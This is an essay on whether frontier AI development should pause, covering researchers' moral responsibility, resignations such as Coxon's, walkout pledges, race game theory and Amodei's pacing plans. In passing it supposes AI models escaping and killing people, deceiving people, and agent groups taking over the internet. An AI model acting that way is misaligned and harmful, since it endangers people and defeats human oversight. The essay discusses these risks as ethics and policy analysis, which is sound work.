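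Doctors may also find ways to extend life without superintelligence, which Bostrom agrees would greatly strengthen the case for waiting. If we became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90% within five years, he writes, we could wait 50 years for superintelligence and run a lower risk of death than we now face over ten years. In one scenario where AGI already exists and the risk from AI starts at 80%, cutting the death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds lengthens the best pause from about six years to 18. But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a serious gap in a paper that treats superintelligence as the cure for ageing.

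A ban on training more capable models would still let researchers use existing ones and build specialised systems that predict how proteins fold or which drugs will work. Barnett doubts this would be enough. He argues that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners depended on other industries, such as the large-scale production of liquid helium. He expects much more from general-purpose agents that can do most kinds of work, and thinks the same abilities make them both useful and dangerous.

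He may be right about the largest benefits. If so, the loss from a pause would be the difference between what superintelligence would achieve and what doctors could do with the AI they already have. That difference might be very large, but nobody can measure it by counting everyone who dies.

### What people want

People alive now care about more than their own lifespans. Bostrom discusses grandparents who would accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but adds that young people love their parents and grandparents too, so he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. That may be true of wishes about people already alive, but this argument leaves out the wish for humanity to continue, which a person can have without any particular descendant in mind.

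The strength of that wish is unclear. A commenter on Bostrom's paper argues that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died. Another points to falling birth rates, and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked directly did not find extinction uniquely bad. But in the same research, more people found it uniquely bad when asked to think about the long-term consequences. We should listen to the people who considered those consequences, since anyone deciding whether to risk extinction ought to consider them first.

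In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that it counts only people alive today and mostly ignores what they want. He expects that an average person, asked what chance of dying in 2030 she would accept in order to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd and not agree to even 1%. He regards it as an especially bad kind of paternalism to risk everyone's life on the assumption that she is confused about her own interests. He also criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

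In reply to other critics, Bostrom acknowledged that he was working out the implications of one part of a complicated morality, not defending the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thought this could inform a decision regardless of who made it. Häggström finds that defence inadequate because he thinks an author is responsible for which half of an argument he publishes first. He feared the paper would encourage Dario Amodei to continue developing AI at full speed, but in September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown.

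## The responsibility of individual researchers

Even if a pause would prevent more deaths than it caused, and frontier developers therefore ought to slow down, it would still be unclear what an individual engineer at one of these companies had done wrong. She may have spent the year making a data pipeline run 2% faster. Thousands of other people worked on the company's models, and if one of the models escaped and killed somebody, nobody could trace the death to her.

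### Many hands

In a 1980 article about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to find anyone who is responsible for the results. Thompson argued that each official answers for what she did and knew, and he rejected blaming only the person at the top or the organisation as a whole. This seems right for an AI company too. A chief executive can't train a model without researchers, so the researchers can't all be innocent, but a receptionist is less responsible than the head of pre-training.

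An engineer's contribution may be too small for anyone to notice. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. In the first raid, each bandit takes one bowl and clearly leaves somebody hungry. A week later, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. All the villagers go hungry again, though none of them could notice the loss of a single bean. Glover concludes that when it takes a hundred such acts to do a noticeable harm, each person has done a hundredth of it.

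Under his rule, if the roughly 5,000 technical researchers at the leading AI companies together created a 5% risk of human extinction, each would be responsible for 80,000 of the 400 million expected deaths. Investors, chipmakers and governments would also share the blame, which would reduce each researcher's share, but not to zero.

However, dividing a total among the people who contributed to it can mislead them about what to do. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a hundred trapped miners whom four people can lift to safety by standing on a platform. A fifth person who joins them could claim a share of twenty lives, even though he has saved nobody. To decide whether to stay in her job, the engineer needs to know what would change if she left.

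Complicity is a different kind of responsibility, which doesn't depend on whether one person's contribution changes the outcome. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), discusses the bomber crews who set fire to Dresden in February 1945. The city would still have burned if any one of them had not taken part. Kutz holds each crew member responsible for the fire because each intentionally took part in a shared plan to start it. Capability researchers don't plan to kill anyone, so the comparison is imperfect. But those who know about the danger intentionally take part in a project that exposes everyone to it. They are more complicit the closer their work is to the dangerous part, the harder it would be for the project to do without them, and the more easily they could have worked elsewhere.

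### What a researcher ought to know

The engineer might answer that she never thought about any of this. Ignorance usually excuses people, but not if they are to blame for it. Holly Smith's "Culpable Ignorance" (1983) describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and blinds it. His medical journal had recently warned about this, but he hadn't read it. He meant well when he gave the oxygen, and his earlier fault was not reading the warning. Philosophers disagree about whether he is to blame for the blindness or only for not reading the journal. Unlike Clifford's shipowner, who stifled his doubts, the doctor had none, so people can be culpably ignorant without deceiving themselves.

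The philosopher Heather Douglas argues in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that scientists have the same duty as everyone else to avoid recklessness and negligence. A scientist is reckless if she knows that her work creates an unreasonable risk and goes ahead, and negligent if she is unaware of the risk but would have known about it had she taken reasonable care. Douglas expects scientists to foresee only what competent colleagues in the same field could. By this standard, a physicist in 1935 could not be blamed for failing to foresee the atomic bomb, but a nuclear physicist who still hadn't considered it by the summer of 1939, after the discovery of fission, was negligent.

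Some scientists say that their job is to discover things and that other people should worry about the consequences. Douglas answers that those people would need to understand the research in detail and have the authority to change it. Few scientists would welcome such close supervision, so if they want to direct their own work, they have to consider its consequences themselves.

On Douglas's reasoning, an engineer at a frontier developer can leave this task to the company's safety team only if the team is able to do it. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). His colleagues can no longer reasonably assume that he has the problem under control.

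Douglas's standard allows for disagreement. Competent researchers disagree widely about the risk from AI, and some put it close to zero. An engineer who has read the arguments and finds them unconvincing may be mistaken, but she isn't negligent. One who has avoided reading them because she suspects she would have to quit has much less of an excuse.

### "Someone else would do it"

Many researchers accept that their work is dangerous but see no point in leaving, since the company would simply hire someone else. This is the replaceability argument:

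1. If I leave, someone else will do the same work just as well.
2. So the harm will be the same whether I leave or stay.
3. If my work makes no difference to a harm, that harm can't make it wrong for me to do the work.
4. So the harm gives me no duty to leave.

Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife has to work to support them all. An older colleague can get him a job at a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The colleague isn't keen on them either, but points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless. If George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist, who has no such scruples and will probably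 pursue the research with more zeal.

Someone who judges acts only by their results will think that George should obviously take the job. Williams doubted that he should, and denied that the answer was obvious. He thought each of us has a special responsibility for what we do, as opposed to what we fail to stop others doing. In his view, requiring George to drop his deepest convictions whenever someone else's plans make that useful treats him as a mere channel between other people's actions and their outcomes.

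Glover, who discusses a similar weapons scientist, was less sympathetic to people who want to avoid doing wrong themselves when others will suffer for it. If George's refusal really would leave the weapons work to a zealot, the future victims might wish he had taken the job. But Glover also saw how convenient this argument is. In his day, people used it to defend British arms sales to South Africa.

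The first premise is rarely quite true. Suppose 200 equally productive researchers expect to finish a new model in two years, and one of them leaves on the first day. The company takes three months to replace her, and her successor gets 90% as much done. The project loses three months of one person's work, plus a tenth of the remaining 21 months, or 5.1 months in all. The whole team can make that up in about 19 hours. Other assumptions give other delays:

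| Who leaves | Her replacement, three months later | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary researcher | 90% as productive | 19 hours late |
| An ordinary researcher | Equally productive | 11 hours late |
| An ordinary researcher | 15% more productive | Half an hour early |
| A star who does the work of ten | Does the work of five | 20 days late |

So even George's zealous rival would have to be about a seventh more productive than George to make up for the months the post was empty.

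A delay of 19 hours matters when eight billion lives are at stake. If a year's delay lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it saves 80 million lives on average, and 19 hours save about 170,000. The same delay also postpones whatever superintelligence would do for the sick. If superintelligence would have prevented every death, a 19-hour delay loses about 130,000 lives, so her resignation saves about 40,000 on balance. If a year's delay lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, her resignation loses more lives than it saves. A resignation that does nothing except slow the work is therefore worthwhile only if a general slowdown would be, and being replaceable makes both the benefit and the harm smaller.

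The calculation assumes that superintelligence will arrive only when her company builds it. If a rival is ahead, or if her team spends most of its time waiting for chips, her departure may delay nothing. But if the company replaces her by hiring from a competitor, the competitor then has a vacancy to fill. The field as a whole loses a skilled researcher and gains whoever fills the last vacancy in the chain, who may be much less able than her immediate successor.

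Even when the first premise is true, the third is doubtful. A hired killer who knows that another killer would have taken the contract has still murdered someone. If the third premise were true, the members of a large enough group could do anything without acting wrongly, as long as each had a substitute. Kutz's account of complicity avoids this result because it bases responsibility on what a person takes part in, which doesn't depend on whether a substitute was available.

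The argument also leaves out the effect on colleagues, who notice when someone they respect gives up a good job on principle. If each resignation leads on average to half of another, one resignation will eventually become two, counting the first. It also ignores what the researcher does next, which could be safety research or telling the public what she knows.

People who join a company to do safety research often argue that they do no harm there because someone else would have taken the job. The same argument applies to the good they do, so if their replacement would have been equally capable, it removes most of their credit as well as most of their blame.

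### The dispute over human feedback

Safety researchers have had this argument about their own work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers the second one rates highly. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and three colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. They wanted a way to give AI systems goals that nobody can write down as a formula.

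In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, though GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger. The smaller model probably contained less knowledge, but it followed instructions much better. The same technique helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Safety researchers had made the product easier to control, which also made it far easier to sell.

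Christiano defended the work on RLHF in January 2023. He argued that the technique had not mattered much to companies' profits so far, because training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He also argued that other people would have been increasingly likely to develop it anyway, and that safety researchers account for only a small part of total progress. He added that avoiding the technique would create an "overhang", in which people underestimate what AI can do and then face a more sudden change when they find out.

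In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), staff at the AI safety company Conjecture objected that few people were working at the cutting edge before ChatGPT, so nobody could assume that an obvious idea would soon occur to someone else. They thought that a small push early in a period of exponential growth has large effects later, and that many safety researchers making the same excuse would together speed up capability research considerably. They added that money and prestige reward capability work, so people will find plausible arguments for it whether or not it is justified. They wanted overwhelming evidence before anyone advanced capabilities for the sake of safety.

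The point about exponential growth is weaker than it looks. If capability doubles every year, a one-off gain of 10% brings every later milestone forward by about 50 days, however distant the milestone is. But if a gain speeds up growth itself, so that capability doubles every eleven months, a milestone ten doublings away arrives ten months early. ChatGPT probably sped up growth in this way, because it attracted a great deal of investment. So the more serious charge against RLHF is that it helped to start a boom, which would have been much harder to foresee in 2017 than a better chatbot.

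Three of the inventors have since publicly expressed alarm about the industry. Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and moved to Anthropic. Amodei and Christiano now want developers to slow down. Christiano has moved towards Conjecture's conclusion, since in 2023 he worried that slower progress would lead to more abrupt change later. But the halt he proposes concerns today's training algorithms, and he can consistently support it without regretting his 2017 work.

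RLHF also hasn't solved the problem it was meant to help with. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that researchers still have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Supporters of RLHF can reply that a small improvement is better than none, and that models without it would be harder to use safely. But to justify the work, they would also have to show that this improvement outweighed the effect of speeding up AI development.

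### Rotblat and Coxon

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos early in 1944. He feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb and thought only the threat of retaliation could stop him using it. In his essay "Leaving the Bomb Project" (1985), he recalled a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late in the year Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their own project. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

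American security officers suspected Joseph Rotblat of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving the Manhattan Project. His departure had no visible effect on the project, and the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima less than eight months later. Rotblat took up medical physics and helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

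He also described why other scientists, who had joined to build the bomb before Germany did, stayed after Germany was out of the race. Many wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

Jacob Coxon, who did capability research on pre-training, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years in the industry, nearly all of it at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic. In a series of posts on X, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought that people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but felt bound to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.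 According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he added that fixing this might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

Some of what he said was milder than the headlines. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He told reporters that AI was safe to use today and that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected a company in a race to do so eventually. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still owned equity in OpenAI. A ban would probably reduce the value of that equity, so his financial interests don't explain his warning.

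Several of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him but stayed at Anthropic. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, but said Anthropic was trying its best. Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Five days after the resignation, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

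Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon offered no documents, named no project that anyone could shut down and proposed no legislation. She also quotes a journalist who said Coxon wasn't a whistleblower because he revealed no wrongdoing at a specific company. These criticisms are fair but incomplete. Coxon did claim that senior people who sound calm in the press are frightened in private. Outsiders couldn't easily check this, but his colleagues could, and they confirmed it under their own names.

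By 13 September his first post had 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Leike's got in 2024. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, thinks the timing was right because Americans had turned against data centres that year. He also cautions that a belief can spread through repetition alone, whether or not it is true, so the number of views is not evidence for the post's warning.

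The political effects are harder to measure. Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action, and some proposed a select committee on AI or a compulsory "kill switch". Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, found no sign that Republican leaders, whose party controlled both chambers, thought the matter pressing. Bernie Sanders had announced his bill five days before Coxon resigned, so the resignation didn't prompt it. New York's city council invited Coxon to testify on 5 October as it considered its own AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The companies continued to develop more powerful models. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

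Rotblat left when his reason for taking part disappeared. Coxon's rivals were all still in the race when he left, so he had to reject the idea that a race could justify the work. Coxon's position is harder to defend because his critics can still say that someone worse might win. But unlike Rotblat, who could not warn even the people in the next office, Coxon could explain himself to the public immediately.

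### Staying inside

Hubinger and Coxon seem to agree about the danger, yet one stayed and the other left. People who stay usually say that they can make models safer, learn things that outsiders can't, and raise the alarm if necessary. All of this can be true, since staff see models months before the public does and someone has to be present to object to a release. Hubinger's warning was also more credible because he still worked at Anthropic and had strong commercial reasons to keep quiet.

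The first argument against staying is that safety researchers can speed up the race. They make products more reliable, which brings in money for the next training run, and RLHF is an example of how large that effect can be. They also make the company more respectable, because outsiders may reasonably infer that AI can't be very dangerous if the people who understand it best keep building it. Hubinger's statement partly corrects this impression, but safety researchers who never speak in public do nothing to correct it.

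Jobs also change people. An employee makes friends, gets used to the salary and has more shares vesting every few months. Coxon described what sometimes felt to him like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped colleagues justify pushing ahead. Marks remarked that senior staff worry most, which suggests that a career in AI doesn't make people complacent. But they keep working, so the job may make them less willing to act on their fears even if it doesn't reduce those fears. A new employee could guard against this by writing down what would make her leave and giving a copy to a friend outside the industry. Rotblat had such a condition in mind and left when it was met.

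Whether a researcher should leave an AI company depends largely on the work they do there. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so Anthropic lost none of its safety research when he left, but it would lose a good deal if Hubinger did. Coxon may therefore have been right to leave and Hubinger right to stay, even if their estimates of the risk are the same. The case for staying is strongest for someone whose objections have changed a decision and who is free to speak publicly. It is weak for a pre-training researcher who hopes to become influential one day.

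### Refusing, resigning, warning and organising

A researcher who decides that the work is wrong may have a duty to refuse it, resign, warn others or organise with colleagues, and these duties don't always go together. For example, Rotblat refused and resigned without warning anyone at the time, while Hubinger warned others without resigning.

The most basic duty is to refuse. A researcher who knows that a particular training run is wrong shouldn't help with it, even if refusing would annoy the company. She may be able to refuse without resigning, by asking for a transfer to safety research. She has a duty to resign only if the company won't let her refuse, or if everything she could do there would add to the harm. Resigning is a greater financial sacrifice for a visa holder with a family than for a millionaire, so we should blame the visa holder less for staying.

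A researcher's duty to warn depends on her knowing something important that the people in danger don't know, and it continues after she leaves her employer. Critics are right to want specifics, but she may owe her employer confidentiality about some of them, and publishing details of a dangerous technique could do harm. She can often tell a regulator or legislator what she can't post online. Even a vague warning is useful if colleagues can confirm it.

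Organising responds most directly to the problem of many hands, because a group can achieve what no member could alone. For the same reason, one person can have a duty to try but not a duty to succeed. In *Stop pushing the bus*, a forum exchange about whether capability researchers should strike, one participant objected that this would not be a strike in the usual sense. Strikers go back to work when their employer makes concessions, but these researchers object to the work itself. He thought the proposal really meant that they should ask for other work or quit. A commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised* pointed out that union contracts already deal with many of the things researchers fear, including dismissal, visas and shares that vest during a strike. The same commenter mentioned a union drive at DeepMind's London office over military contracts, where staff had begun to consider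 "research strikes".

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a conditional pledge. Each signer would promise to stop capability work for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier laboratory also signed. The post leaves both numbers open and suggests counting OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek as the frontier laboratories. Signers could take leave, walk out, or stay at work but work only on safety. An anonymous survey would first find out whether researchers would accept any version of the pledge. If enough would, a website would verify where signers worked, keep their names secret until the condition was met, and publish running totals for each laboratory without naming it.

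Under a conditional pledge, nobody has to walk out until enough other researchers have promised to, and no company gains on the rest by keeping all its staff. This avoids the main problem with acting alone. Signers can also answer the replaceability argument, since a company can't quickly replace a large part of its research team.

The pledge would delay the model less than one might expect. In the earlier example, if 60 of the 200 researchers stopped for three months and then returned, the model would be about 27 days late. If the same 60 resigned for good and the company replaced them all within three months, it would be about 48 days late. But very few people will resign for good, and many more might agree to stop for three months if others joined them. A walkout at seven laboratories at once would also be a remarkable public warning.

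The author acknowledges that signers could lose their jobs, and that a foreign researcher on an H-1B visa who did so would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Chinese researchers might also face trouble with their government. Nobody has found a way to verify a work email address without any risk that the employer finds out. Because the condition covers every laboratory, too few signatures at one would prevent the walkout at all of them. Dropping the Chinese companies would make the condition easier to meet, but some Western researchers might then refuse to sign.

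The author argues that even a failed pledge would be useful, because it would show that governments can't rely on researchers to restrain the industry. But failure wouldn't prove this, since a pledge might also fail because people distrusted the website or disliked the wording. Legislators would still learn more from a published count of researchers ready to stop than from signatures on an open letter, because each researcher counted would have promised to give something up.

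The author, replying to a commenter, thought that companies still needed their human researchers but that the time when a walkout could have a major effect might be ending. As AI systems do more of the research, a company will lose less when its staff walk out, and eventually it may be able to carry on without them.

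## Stopping while rivals continue

A frontier developer, like its engineers, can say that someone else would do the work anyway, but this excuse is weaker for a company. An engineer who resigns may delay a model by hours, whereas the industry would lose much of its capacity if a leading company stopped. A company's managers worry more that a rival would win, and governments have the same worry.

### Three duties

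Some duties to stop apply whatever anyone else does. An army must not torture its prisoners even if the enemy tortures, because torture wrongs the prisoners just as much either way. Other duties depend on what others do. A fishing crew in a shrinking fishery ought to keep to a fair quota if the other crews do, but if they don't, its restraint only leaves more fish for them to take.

Anyone who excuses their own conduct by pointing to other people's also has a duty to seek an agreement with them. A skipper who says he would accept a quota if everyone did, but misses every meeting where the crews try to set one, cannot fairly use that excuse. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), which asked for a pacing framework in September, applies this to AI. It says that coordinated pacing is probably the only thing that can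 prevent a catastrophe, and that the companies have a "moral responsibility" to arrange it.

Capability research resembles torture in that a training run that might kill people wrongs them if nothing justifies it. It also resembles overfishing, because stopping the run protects people only if a rival's run wouldn't kill them anyway. Whether a developer must stop alone therefore depends on how much safer stopping would make everyone and how much worse the world would be if the rival won.

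### One game, three sets of odds

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to race or stop. Winning is worth 1 to a developer, a rival's win 0.5, and a catastrophe 0. If both stop, they finish the work safely later, each with an even chance of winning, so a joint pause is worth 0.75 to each. If both race, each again has an even chance of winning, but only if everyone survives, so each expects 0.75 times the chance of survival.

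Now suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if one developer races and 20% if both do. A developer that races alone expects 0.9 × 1 = 0.90, and the one that stopped expects 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If both race, each expects 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. Each developer does better by racing, whether its rival stops (0.90 against 0.75) or races (0.60 against 0.45). So both race, and each expects 0.60 instead of the 0.75 it would expect if both stopped.

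| Risk if one races / if both race | Both stop | You race, rival stops | You stop, rival races | Both race | Your best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 20% | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 30% / 50% | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.375 | Do what the rival does |
| 40% / 70% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.225 | Stop, whatever the rival does |

Axios called the laboratories' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma", which fits the top row. At 30% and 50%, the problem is trust, because each developer would rather stop if its rival stops but race if its rival races. They don't need much trust, since stopping is the better bet for a developer that sees at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will stop too. At 40% and 70%, a developer that cares only about itself should stop even if its rival continues.

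The prizes are the same in every row, so the developers' beliefs about risk determine which game they are playing. If one developer thinks the middle row is correct and the other thinks the top row is, the second will race regardless, and the first, knowing this, will race too. Promising to stop won't help the worried developer, because its rival would race even if it believed the promise. The worried developer has to convince its rival that the danger is greater than the rival thinks, so publishing evidence of danger can do more to bring about a joint pause than a pledge can.

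### Whose gains count

The payoffs so far measure what each developer wants for itself. To find out what it ought to do, we need to measure what the outcomes are worth to everyone. Suppose a safe win by your company is worth 1 to the world, a safe win by the rival is worth *v*, and the rival will race whatever you do. At risks of 10% and 20%, joining the race is better for the world only if

0.8 × (1 + *v*)/2 > 0.9 × *v*

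which is true when *v* is below 0.8. So even in the prisoner's dilemma, you should stop alone unless your rival's success would be at least a fifth less valuable to humanity than yours. At 30% and 50% the limit falls to about 0.56, and at 40% and 70% to a third.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could easily show that the world would lose a fifth of the value of superintelligence if the other company built it safely. The American government could make a better case that this much would be lost if a dictatorship built it. The excuse that a rival would win the race is therefore much stronger between countries than between two American companies, although the companies also use it about each other.

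The result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds to the danger. If the company that stops is the careful one, and its example was restraining the others, stopping could increase the risk. Dario Amodei makes roughly this claim about Anthropic.

### "Are we Doomed to an AI Race?"

Roussel and colleagues built a more detailed model of two states competing to develop superintelligence. Each state can either race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause and make its system completely safe. A state that pauses can still win, so pausing is closer to slowing down than to giving up.

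Four quantities determine what each state should do. The first is the leader's advantage in capability. The second is the winner's advantage, *W*, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0 if it does as well as the winner. The third is uncertainty, *σ*, which Roussel and colleagues describe as doubt about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas, a larger *σ* makes small differences in speed matter less. The fourth is *C*, how bad a loss of control would be compared with how good a safe win would be.

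For two equally capable states, write *s* for the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85) and *B* for (1 − *s*)/*σ*. A state should pause if its rival pauses when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*)) / 2(1 − *s*) − 1

and should pause even if its rival races when

*C* ≥ *sW*(e^*B* − 1) / 2(1 − *s*) − 1

The formulas give these thresholds for *C*:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause whatever the rival does |
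|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

With the assumptions in the top row, a government that thinks losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good should join a joint pause but not pause alone. It should pause alone only if it thinks losing control would be about nine times as bad. The threshold for pausing alone is so high because the racing state would beat the pausing one about 82% of the time, so the risk of catastrophe would fall only from 15% to about 12%. The threshold would be lower if two racers made each other more reckless, as in the simpler game.

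The model has four possible "worlds". In Preemption both states race, in Safe Harmony both pause, and in Trust each will pause if it expects the other to. The fourth, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. For example, if the leader would win an even contest 88% of the time, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, then for any *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6 the leader should pause and the laggard should race. American officials fear that China would race while the United States paused, but in the model the leader is still right to pause, since it wins 62% of the time even then.

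Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, and that one is becoming more likely as fear of AI grows. The first conclusion follows from their model, but the model leaves out a good deal. Its states move only once, choose between two policies and each act as a single decision-maker, and the race ends when one wins. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more competitors would leave less room for a pause.

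The second conclusion has weaker support. The evidence cited for it consists of polls, experts' statements, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order of the same year, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The model's outcome depends on how much the people in power fear losing control, and growing public concern affects that fear only if it reaches them.

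### Amodei's change of mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says he thought a pause in 2023 made little sense because he didn't see what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn how to align later ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By contrast, he calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

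He is persuasive about alignment research, but governments could also have used the time to work on ways to track chips and inspect data centres. That work doesn't require a powerful model, and they might have had something ready by 2026.

Two things changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei thinks a group of agents with the same goals as the attackers but greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage, and he worries that within 6–12 months such a group could take over the entire internet. Similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so he doesn't treat the attack as one company's failure. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability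 could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

| Step | What it involves | Who has to act | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's check safety promises, report incidents and help assess how companies train models | One company can do it alone | Anthropic committed to it in September and has begun |
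| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress | Several companies, with government support | A voluntary accord, but no new law |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek terms with authoritarian ones and ways to verify them | Governments | The United States and China have agreed to talk |

Anthropic took the first step alone, but that step contributes to an agreement more than it restrains Anthropic. Evaluators don't slow anything down by themselves. They let other people see whether a company has slowed down, which rivals need to know before they can safely do the same.

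*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also limit the pace of development, partly by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. The difference between 14 days and 60 roughly indicates how much longer Amodei thinks Anthropic can wait if its competitors have to wait too.

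### His case against a pause

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that powerful AI could not be built safely.

The danger from authoritarian states is a strong objection to a pause by democracies alone, but not to a pause that China also joined and inspectors could verify. The benefits of AI are a reason against any delay, including the one he recommends. Someone can believe safe AI is possible and still want to wait until somebody knows how to build it.

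China would presumably carry on if Anthropic stopped, so by promising to stop he also accepts that a large enough risk would create a duty to stop alone, as it does in the bottom row of the game. He and those who want a halt now disagree partly about the size of the risk, which he thinks the right choices can make very small.

He answers them partly with what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a successful, careful company pushes others to copy its precautions. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which Anthropic practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

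Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a leader draws its rivals into the race for superintelligence as well as the race for safety. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still set an example. This is a good reason for Anthropic to give up some of its lead, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should leave the race, since a company that no longer trains models can't show others how to train them carefully.

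### The other companies

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September 2026, and the heads of three competing laboratories supported it within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds that Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia and sells chips to most of the others, had dissented two days earlier.

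That night David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that their call was a bid for favourable rules or an election-season trick. But a company can sincerely want a limit on everyone and still refuse to observe it alone, just as a skipper can vote for a quota and keep fishing until it takes effect. Refusing the dare would show that a company was insincere only if it had claimed a duty to slow down alone, or if it neglected useful steps that it could easily take.

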